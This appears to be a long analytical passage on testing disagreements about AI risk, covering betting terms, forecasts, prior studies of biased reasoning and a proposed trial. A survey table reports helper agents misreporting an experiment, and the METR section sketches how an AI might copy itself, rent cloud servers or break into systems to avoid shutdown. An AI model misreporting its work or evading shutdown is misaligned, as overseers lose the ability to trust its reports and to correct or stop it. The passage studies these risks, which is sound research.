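Before the main runs, twelve collaborators estimated the probability that the original authors would give a paper at least a weak acceptance. Their median was 30%, but individual answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. This spread is the best available evidence of disagreement within the group, but it concerns only what agents could do in June 2026. Two people could both answer 30% and still disagree completely about superintelligence.

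| Event | Expected by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| It gets stuck on errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No, apart from one bug that people fixed |
| It selects or manipulates results to look better | 7 of 11 | No evidence of this |
| The paper has obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes, both exceeded the page limit |
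| It misreports an experiment | 4 of 11 | Helper agents did, but the main agent corrected them |

The collaborators expected the agents' poor judgement but underestimated their engineering. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that an agent would meet a moderate standard, either by answering the question in a new and defensible way or by impressing the reviewer. The reviewers liked the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, but Kirgis and colleagues don't clearly say whether this met the standard. An opponent who had helped write the question would probably have asked how impressed the reviewer had to be.

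The survey also left room to blame an agent's failure on its supporting software. Three collaborators said better software could have prevented an agent from missing the moderate standard, eight said maybe and only one said no. The repeat run with different software makes that excuse less convincing, but the team hadn't agreed beforehand how many such runs would be enough. Africa also took part in the survey before reviewing one of the papers, so one of the judges had already made a prediction about the result.

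The coauthors drew different conclusions from the experiments. Some blamed a lack of creativity, some poor reasoning, and others a tendency to get stuck on an early idea. Some also thought that settling too soon on a negative result was similar to cheating on the test, but the team used a narrower definition and reported no significant cheating. These disagreements matter because better models might soon fix poor reasoning, while a lack of creativity might be harder to overcome.

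Kirgis and colleagues released the survey responses along with the logs, but they didn't compare how people with high and low expectations for AI's future interpreted those logs. They also didn't ask respondents how a success or failure would change their probability of rapid self-improvement. They acknowledge that some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, and that this could have affected the design and the interpretation.

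A believer in rapid progress could also reasonably reply to the two rejections that AI companies might speed up their research by automating tasks with measurable goals, without needing agents that can handle open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues concede this possibility, which is close to the intermediate case that the reader of the joint article described. To test how the two sides interpret such a result, the team could ask each side for conditional forecasts of rapid self-improvement before the agents start. The team plans to test newer models and has invited adversarial collaborations for the follow-up studies.

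## Jointly written questions that met real events

Opponents who agree on a question can still disagree once they know the answer. They may argue about whether the event met the criteria, whether the question captured their original dispute, and how far the answer should change anyone's mind. All three arguments arose over a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). That bet ended in July 2025, but a bet on ten tasks for AI runs until the end of 2027, and the 2023 collaboration's question about dangerous capabilities runs until the end of 2030. Some likely disagreements about these two are already clear.

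### The olympiad bet

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano expects fairly continuous progress, while Yudkowsky thinks a single discovery could produce a large jump. In autumn 2021 they discussed Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* at length and looked for a prediction they disagreed on.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a suitable bet. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend that much until people had already dealt with the risk of misaligned AI. He was willing to bet on growth, and later offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045.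 But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and Christiano admitted that such a late payout would be unsatisfying.

Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. According to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, an article from the AI research group Epoch AI, contestants get four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days, and roughly the top 8% win gold. An "IMO Grand Challenge" to build an AI that could win gold already existed. Yudkowsky doubled a Metaculus forecast to put the chance of success by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and did not claim that Christiano would go lower. Christiano, a former contestant, at first thought 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

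Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) contains the final terms. An AI built before the contest had to win gold, under the usual time limits, at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for this. The hardest problem usually meant problem 6, with a rule for switching to problem 3 in some years.

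The winner would get credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so if an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted them equally could trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, the observer should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. One reader thought this was far too large a reward for a question that neither man had studied carefully, and suggested ratios of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

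Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind, which the CRUX team didn't ask its members to do before the AI research experiments. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden rise in what AI can do, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both changes imply a likelihood ratio of about 2. Because he gave gold only an 8% chance, to be consistent he would have had to lower his 25% only slightly, to just under 24%, if no AI won it.

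### Whether the results met the terms

The Grand Challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and Christiano's terms left it out. The two never fully reconciled the rest of their wording. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and had suggested testing it on past problems that the AI hadn't seen in training. Christiano's version required the AI to exist before the contest.

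The difference mattered to traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. When OpenAI released stronger reasoning models, some traders argued that a gold-level score on the 2024 problems should count, while others said that a model built after the 2024 contest couldn't qualify. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. In a longer note on the Manifold page, he said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. If Yudkowsky claimed victory that way, he wrote, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

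In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of the six problems. Readers can use the Manifold note to check these results against detailed conditions that Christiano wrote before the contest.

| Christiano's condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The AI exists before the contest, and developers don't adjust it after seeing the problems | Both companies announced their results within days of the contest |
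| Full marks on enough problems for gold, with no partial credit | Each model scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, with five complete solutions |
| No more than four and a half hours for each day's problems | Both companies said their models kept to the limit |
| One final proof for each problem | Each model made a single submission |
| Grading that looks defensible | IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's |

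The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about results like these. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes him comparing them to those of a human team whose leader gives students extra days, submits only their best solutions, or quietly withdraws the team if they fail. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could win gold with these advantages. Tao said he wouldn't comment on a company's self-reported results unless it had disclosed its methods before the contest.

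Christiano had addressed some of these problems in his note. An AI could write many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one itself, and a company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and then report the best. Christiano expected companies to grade their own work and planned to accept any reasonable verdict. Google's official grading made that leniency largely unnecessary.

According to a later comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the Manifold question resolved yes and Christiano confirmed the result. The rules required only Christiano or Yudkowsky to acknowledge success. Christiano had lost, so his acknowledgement is better evidence that the terms were met than Yudkowsky's would have been.

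Christiano would have won if the bet had been worded slightly differently. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), another Manifold question about the same contest, counted any AI that at least some outsiders could use, and it resolved no. The Grand Challenge's original rule required open-source release, which is a much harder condition to meet, so the same two performances wouldn't have counted if the bet had kept that rule.

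### Whether the medal measured the dispute

Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He thought it gave little evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas where many people work, because few people had invested in theorem proving. It also didn't test whether AI would attract huge investment before it transformed the economy. He and Yudkowsky had looked for disagreements on questions closer to these subjects but found none they could bet on.

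A medal was also a noisy measure of mathematical ability. A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar competition pointed out that the five easiest problems in 2015 would have suited specialised software, which could have won gold without the kind of reasoning the sixth problem required. Christiano largely agreed, and had raised his estimate for gold partly because an AI would have several chances at an easy set of problems. His forecast about the hardest problem was supposed to test his real intuition, though he admitted his rule for choosing that problem was imperfect.

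In 2025, Yudkowsky won the bet about gold. But the event to which Christiano had given 4% didn't happen, because his rule picked problem 6, which neither model solved. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* therefore describes the outcome as "not super clear cut".

The medal doesn't settle the argument about sudden jumps either. Google's systems scored 28 points in 2024, with more time than human contestants get, and 35 points in 2025. Someone who shares Christiano's general view could see this as fast but continuous progress, while Yudkowsky's supporters could point out how far it exceeded Christiano's forecast. After the results, one reader of the original post admitted to having lost track of which views had produced the disagreement.

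### How much the medal should have changed people's minds

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about new abilities. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five problems that the models solved at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. Google had announced in May that a model had solved a competition problem rated 30, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The first five were therefore too easy to show much that was new, and failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI does credit the models with better reliability, since they produced five complete proofs without a second chance.

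This is a good argument about what the models could do, but the type of system also matters. Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics, had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold in 2025 and said in advance that a medal for solving the easier problems wouldn't mean much. He was still surprised that language models had become good enough at proofs to win gold so soon. OpenAI stressed that its model used general methods and no outside tools, which would make the result more relevant to other kinds of work.

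Readers of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* disagreed about the medal's significance. One said that it was obviously coming and shouldn't change the mind of anyone who had paid attention. Another replied that the Manifold price had been about 40% shortly before the announcement. A third doubted that success at proofs would carry over to tasks that are harder to check, because software can in principle verify a proof once someone has translated it into a formal language. The market price is good evidence that the timing surprised many people, but it can't show how much we can infer from a medal about AI in general.

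Christiano had planned for almost exactly this outcome. He wrote that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his views would move in the same direction but "somewhat" less. He didn't give new numbers for this case, so nobody can check whether he followed his plan. He had also partly changed his mind before the contest. In his Manifold note, he said public progress in mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. His 2022 forecast of how one event would change his mind is hard to test, because the effect of that event is hard to separate from the effect of three years of other news.

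### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. The tasks come from two lists that Marcus had proposed earlier as tests of artificial general intelligence. Marcus and Brundage removed tasks that required physical action, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on robot hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

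| Level of ability | What AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably build more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that software can check |

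Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Each has promised to donate his own stake even if he wins, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes.

At these odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91%, and for Marcus if he thinks Brundage's chance is anything lower. Someone who thought Brundage had an 80% chance could still take Marcus's side, and the two men added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In the olympiad bet, both sides gave probabilities, so observers could calculate how much credit the winner deserved. They can't do that here because Marcus gave no probability.

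A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the result. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They can also count a task that no AI has attempted, provided they think one could have done it by the deadline with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but they can't use a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks.

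In October 2026, the bet has more than a year left to run, and its terms include no interim scoring. The rule about unattempted tasks also makes it hard for outsiders to keep a running count, since a lack of public successes doesn't prove that AI can't do a task. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but only 54 people had taken part. Forecasters on the site also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. The two forecasts are consistent because the second requires far fewer tasks and allows two more years.

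The judges' hardest decisions will probably concern the most demanding tasks. Even if AI does everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do, Brundage still needs two of the remaining four tasks. Only the task about proofs has a numerical pass mark. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about that task and then discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. The revised version requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. It also restricts which earlier results those papers may rely on, although Marcus and Brundage left one limit to be announced later.

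If AI passes that test and all the easier ones, the bet depends on whether it can produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery good enough for a major prize. Experts disagree about whether work is that good even when people have done it. The judges also have to decide what "little or no human involvement" means, for example whether it covers a novel if somebody gave the AI the idea and chose the best of several drafts.

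The two men agreed in advance that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They didn't say what fewer than eight would mean. One reader thought the terms favored Marcus, because most people wouldn't expect a general intelligence to win major prizes. Marcus would win whether an AI did two of the tasks or seven, even though an AI that did seven would be extraordinary. To learn from the result, observers will need the judges to publish a verdict on each task.

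### The question about dangerous capabilities

The 2023 collaboration's METR question resolves yes only if an evaluator finds that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Each part of the question could be disputed.

| Part of the question | What opponents could dispute |
|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reaches the conclusion | Whether the evaluator is independent and similar enough, and whether a cautious report amounts to a conclusion |
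| Models can copy themselves | Whether a copy made with people's help, or inside a simplified test, is enough |
| Models can acquire resources | Whether success with simulated money or accounts shows that a model could do it in the real world |
| Models can avoid being shut down | What kind of shutdown attempt a model has to survive |

The last part seems the most ambiguous. The criteria require a model to be able to resist attempts to shut it down "in the wild", meaning outside a controlled environment. A LessWrong reader confused by this suggested two interpretations. In one, an AI rents space from several cloud companies and pays in different ways, so that if somebody deletes one copy, another can start a replacement. In the other, an AI breaks into secure private computer systems and runs across them without any central point. The reader thought the second would take a team of human engineers.

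Evaluators normally test models in controlled environments because they don't want an AI to spread outside them. They would therefore have to infer from a safe test what a model could do outside it, which makes Blake's objection about artificial test conditions more serious. The question concerns what models *can* do, so it could resolve yes because of a model that never tries to escape.

A test of a single ability can't settle the question. A model might copy itself between computers with accounts and passwords from a researcher, but this wouldn't show that it could pay for new computers or survive a determined attempt to remove it. AI agents have already caused real security incidents, but the answer will be yes only if METR or a similar group concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three abilities.

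In 2023 the two groups explained why the answer would matter to them. Rosenberg and colleagues report that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make the sceptics more worried, while a "no" would reassure the concerned group because it would mean several years of progress without these abilities becoming apparent. Either answer could therefore bring the groups' forecasts closer together, but the expected effect was small. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

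The question could resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2030. Until then, each year without a positive finding should reassure the concerned group a little, provided that evaluators are looking for these abilities and have access to the strongest models. Otherwise, the lack of a finding is very weak evidence that the models don't have them.

Participants could also accept the official answer without changing their forecasts much. Someone who shares Eve's suspicion of safety organisations' incentives could agree that METR had reached the required conclusion but give it little weight. If the answer was no, a concerned expert could argue that the evaluators had failed to bring out the models' full abilities.

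Other people's reactions to the answer may also matter. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. They think a more likely explanation than a desire to conform is that a change of mind among trusted people signals surprising new information. If so, a sceptic who hears that METR has reported all three abilities may wait to see whether other sceptics find the report convincing.

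## Experiments on whether a shared task changes how people read the same evidence

An answer to an agreed question will only help settle the dispute over AI risk if both camps take it to mean roughly the same thing. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly through disputes unrelated to AI. Joint question-writing might help because the opponents write the question themselves, accept common criteria for the answer, have to pay attention to the other side's view, and talk to each other. These elements usually come together, so it takes an experiment to find out which of them matter.

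### Opponents who read the same two studies

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested what happens when both sides of a dispute read identical evidence. The experimenters picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from a survey of 151 Stanford students. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain how students rated the studies.

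| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing the study finding deterrence was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the study finding no deterrence was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in attitude after both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 |

(Averages on scales from −8 to 8. A positive change is towards capital punishment.)

Students first saw only each study's result, and at that point both sides reported moving in the direction of the finding. Their reactions diverged only after they read about the method, the critics' objections and the researchers' replies. Supporters then reported that even the study against deterrence had moved them 0.7 points towards capital punishment. The details seem to have given each side reasons to dismiss the result it disliked. This is a reason to agree on what counts as a good test before anyone knows the result.

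Students reported how far they thought their attitudes had moved, rather than stating their attitudes before and after for researchers to compare. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation over capital punishment when people reported their own change, and it was generally stronger among those with extreme views. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) describes real polarisation, in which moderates become extreme, as an infrequent result of reading mixed evidence. Some people who appear to polarise start with no view and end up with a moderate one. The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group that read nothing, or read only one side. When later experimenters randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they had read.

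People can also read a study correctly and still have a low opinion of it. Suppose everyone thinks a study has a 50% chance of being sound. Sound studies always get the right answer, and unsound ones are no better than a coin toss. A finding of no deterrence is then three times as likely if there is no deterrence as if there is. Someone who was 90% sure of deterrence should fall to 75%, and someone who was 10% sure should fall to about 4%. Both have applied the same likelihood ratio, but the first should now give the study only a 17% chance of being sound, and the second should give it 64%. If METR reports that a model has dangerous abilities and sceptics complain about the report's quality, their complaints alone won't show how much the report has changed their views.

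Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) thought biased judgements come from failing to consider that the opposite might be true. In *Considering the opposite*, they tested whether getting people to consider it would reduce the bias. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people take in new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test a first impression of somebody's personality. In the first, participants had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result. This reduced the bias and worked better than telling people to be fair and unbiased.

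The 1984 participants didn't have to meet an opponent or agree on anything, so this is evidence only about the effect of paying attention to the other side. If a short instruction removes much of the bias, researchers need to show that eight weeks of joint question-writing adds something. Conditional forecasts may already have a similar effect, because a participant has to imagine both answers and say what each would mean before knowing which is true.

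### Rival researchers who agreed on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, the people reading the evidence have helped design the test and often have a professional stake in the result. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together researchers who disagreed about how political views relate to rigid thinking. Some thought conservatives were more rigid than liberals, some thought the two were about equal, and others thought extremists on both sides were the most rigid.

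The rivals first listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, rated each one independently, and then met to resolve their differences. The only measure everybody considered fair and valid was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. They then tested pairs of political statements on 2,012 Americans to find pairs that favoured neither side. One pair consisted of the claims that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. The rivals also looked for sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

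In the two main experiments, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. The researchers could therefore measure the change instead of asking participants to report it, although some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The moderator who did the analysis hadn't published first-authored work supporting any of the three theories.

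Liberals and conservatives both moved towards the evidence on average. In the first experiment, liberals moved 20.4 points and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views moved slightly less than moderates. But depending on the topic, 11% to 25% of people rated a statement as *less* accurate after reading evidence for it.

The rivals agree on the size and direction of these effects but not on which theory they support. Bowes and colleagues accept that some researchers will see the results as reasonably strong support for the view that conservatives are more rigid. The difference appeared in both experiments, with materials chosen to be fair to each side. Other researchers will reply that a difference of two or three points on a scale from −100 to 100 is close to no difference.

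The rivals had deliberately left room for this argument. They never agreed on the smallest effect that would count, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary, and they planned to interpret the results together afterwards. So they had agreed on how to measure the effect but not on what to conclude from it. In the AI debate, this would be like agreeing exactly how to test whether a model can copy itself without agreeing how much a success should raise anyone's probability of catastrophe.

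Giving every rival a veto also had a drawback, since it eliminated 43 of the 44 measures. Bowes and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found much larger effects because some used measures confounded with ideology. This may well be right, but the joint test then left out measures used in many of the studies the camps had been arguing about. Sceptics and concerned experts with the same veto might end up with questions that nobody objects to but few of them think matter.

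A large test of two theories of consciousness ended in a similar way in 2025. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and of integrated information theory had agreed on predictions before the Cogitate Consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people looking at images. Workspace theory, which gives the front of the brain a central role, predicted a burst of activity there when an image disappeared, but the recordings mostly didn't show one. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronised activity at the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find either. Some of each theory's other predictions did better. Neither camp gave up its theory, and each looked for reasons why the test of its failed prediction might have been inadequate.

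Mellers, Yuan and colleagues had more success in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026. Mellers had collected the data for Kahneman and Hertwig's joint experiments 25 years earlier. The new dispute was about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they overestimate more when the minority in the pictures is also a minority in their own community.

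Language models extracted and organised each side's claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered experiments. These varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. People did overestimate more when the group was a minority both among the faces and in their community, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

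This question was probably easier to settle than the one about rigidity because the camps disagreed about whether an effect existed, not how large it had to be. Strong evidence can also move people's estimates closer together without changing how they read it. If one camp starts at 80% and the other at 20%, and both apply a likelihood ratio of 10, they end up at about 98% and 71%, which narrows the gap from 60 points to about 26. Few events in the next several years are likely to provide such strong evidence about AI catastrophe.

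Mellers and colleagues point out that they didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration or any other way of resolving disputes, so nobody can tell whether the language models helped, or whether the collaboration did. The camps might have converged just as much if someone else had run the same two experiments and sent them the results.

### Judges with different prior beliefs

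Research on AI debate does have a comparison condition. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific papers.

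In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In another 448, a single copy argued, as an adviser, for an assigned answer that had a 50% chance of being correct. Judges could ask questions in both formats, and they gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after the arguments.

| Judges | Correct before debate | After debate | Correct before single adviser | After single adviser |
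|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over the single adviser was much larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptical ones (5 points). But debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The advantages differed because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones more accurate. Neither the 5-point advantage among sceptical judges nor the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

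Mainstream judges often gave up correct answers when nobody argued the other side. When a single adviser argued against an answer they had got right, they were still right afterwards only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of all single-adviser sessions and 9% of all debate sessions.

Debate also improved calibration, meaning how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did with a single adviser. Even after debates, judges were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

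The experiment varied whether judges had to hear both sides, but it also varied how much argument they heard, because two debaters produce more than one adviser. Including a single adviser who had to present both cases would have helped to separate these effects. The judges didn't help choose the claims or decide how to settle them, and they didn't talk to anyone from the other camp. The equal improvement is encouraging but doesn't prove that the two groups read the evidence alike, because they may have improved on different claims.

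In experiments like this, simulated people may be useful for checking facts, but they're a poor guide to how real sceptics respond. When GPT-4o played judges with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, it was right after as many as 78.5% of debates, more often than the participants themselves. But it matched the answer of the person it was imitating only about 66% of the time, and guessing would have achieved 50%.

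### Two studies about AI risk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

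Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, once before the event and once after. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from about 51% to 57%. Of these 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

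Newcomers to the subject clearly moved more than people who had read a great deal about it. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine went up and none went down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two went down and none went up, but two people are too few to show that experts react differently.

Kestin and Soares compared two answers to the same question, which is better than asking people whether they changed their minds. But they had no control group, such as an audience that heard the talk without Kestin's objections, so we can't tell what the two-sided conversation added. Soares was also the speaker making the case for concern, and they acknowledge that people who had just heard him may have felt pressure to report a higher number. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title.

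The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, meaning that the survey results are 3,734 times as probable if people who changed their answers tended to go up than if they were equally likely to go up or down. This ratio doesn't measure how strong the audience found the case about AI. An average that moves from 50.5% to 56.9% implies a ratio of only about 1.3 for the case itself.

People's first estimates didn't significantly predict who would change their answer. This is slight evidence that people with low and high first estimates reacted similarly, but the answer ranges could hide large differences. Someone who went from 1% to 4% would have roughly quadrupled their odds, but the survey would have recorded no change because both answers fall in the "under 5%" range.

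PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. When the arguments for AI risk came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. Without the counterarguments, people were slightly more likely to raise them, by an average of 1.3%. The size of the changes depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so researchers should use the same format for everyone.

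In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave assessors common criteria and real incidents, using a system of the same name that searches 2,034 recorded AI incidents for cases relevant to a new product. The 21 participants, graduate students and researchers familiar with AI, each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then looked at the incidents RiskLens recommended, along with possible scenarios and suggested ratings for likelihood, harm and urgency. At the end they could revise their diagrams.

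Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and confidence. One said their judgement had at first been "just like a gut feeling", but they could now justify it with the incident descriptions. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody independent rated the plans and there was no control condition. A second attempt at a diagram might well be better than the first without any help.

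The participants also weren't opponents, and each assessed a product of their own, so the study can't show whether incidents bring different readings closer together. It does show criteria changing because users objected to them. Participants said that RiskLens overlooked things such as vulnerable groups, national laws and existing safeguards, and the researchers added 13 new criteria. A language model acting as judge preferred RiskLens's recommendations to those of a simple text search in 86.2% of comparisons before the change and 91.4% after it. In the second test, however, the judge was also using criteria based on what participants had said, so the improvement may partly show that RiskLens had become better at meeting its own new standards. Two opposed groups that wrote their own criteria would need an outside check for the same reason.

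### A trial that would separate the elements

None of these studies randomly assigned people who disagree about AI risk to either write questions together or answer questions written for them. The 2023 collaboration had no comparison group, so it also couldn't show the effect of joint writing. The table lists what each study introduced.

| Study | Element | Comparison group | Evidence of change |
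|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues, 1979 | None, only the same evidence | No | Self-reported |
| Lord and colleagues, 1984 | Attention to the opposite result | Yes | Participants' judgements |
| Bowes and colleagues | Joint authorship, common criteria and discussion | None for the researchers | Researchers' interpretations |
| Cogitate | Joint predictions and common criteria | None for the researchers | Researchers' interpretations |
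| Mellers and colleagues, 2026 | Joint authorship, with AI help | None for the researchers | Researchers' confidence |
| Rahman and colleagues | Attention to both sides | Yes | Measured accuracy |
| Kestin and Soares | Discussion, mostly as listeners | No | Estimates before and after |
| Tang and colleagues | Common criteria | No | Mostly self-reported |

Both studies with a comparison group concern attention to the other side. There is therefore some evidence that making people consider an opposing view helps, and almost none about whether it matters who writes the question. To find out, researchers could pair each sceptic with a concerned opponent and randomly assign the pairs to four conditions:

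| Condition | What the pair does |
|---|---|
| Answering | Each person studies and answers given questions alone |
| Opposite view | Each person also writes down how the opponent would answer, and why |
| Discussion | The two opponents discuss the given questions, then answer separately |
| Joint writing | The two opponents write questions and resolution criteria together, then answer separately |

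Everyone should spend the same number of hours on the task. Once pairs in the joint-writing condition have written their questions, the experimenters should give each set to one pair in each of the other conditions. Otherwise, any difference might arise only because joint writing produces better questions. To test the effect of common criteria, a fifth condition could give pairs the same questions without the resolution criteria.

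The answers also have to come soon. Pairs could write questions about what an AI system will do in a test that an outside team can run within a few weeks, like the CRUX experiments. The same team would judge the result.

Before the test, participants would privately give P(U|C) and P(U|not C). They would also give their probability of U immediately before and after learning the result, which leaves little time for other news to interfere. If these two probabilities are p₀ and p₁, the likelihood ratio that a person has applied is

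LR = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)].

The main outcome for each pair would be the distance between their two ratios:

Distance = |ln LR(sceptic) − ln LR(concerned)|.

The logarithm treats ratios of 3 and one third as equally far from 1. Suppose the result moves the concerned person from 25% to 40%, a ratio of 2. If the sceptic moves from 1% to 1.5%, the ratio is about 1.5 and the distance is about 0.3. If the sceptic instead falls to 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.5 and the distance is about 1.4. The gap between their probabilities is almost the same in both cases (38.5 and 39.5 points), although in the second case they read the result in opposite ways.

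A small distance could also mean that both people ignored the result, since two ratios of 1 have a distance of zero. The researchers would therefore need to report how far people moved too. They could compare each ratio with the one implied by the person's conditional forecasts, to see whether people respond to the answer as they said they would.

Partners might agree out of politeness or out of loyalty to a question they wrote. To check this, all participants could read a second test result that no pair had written about. If the joint writers also interpreted that result more similarly than the other pairs did, the effect would extend beyond their own questions.

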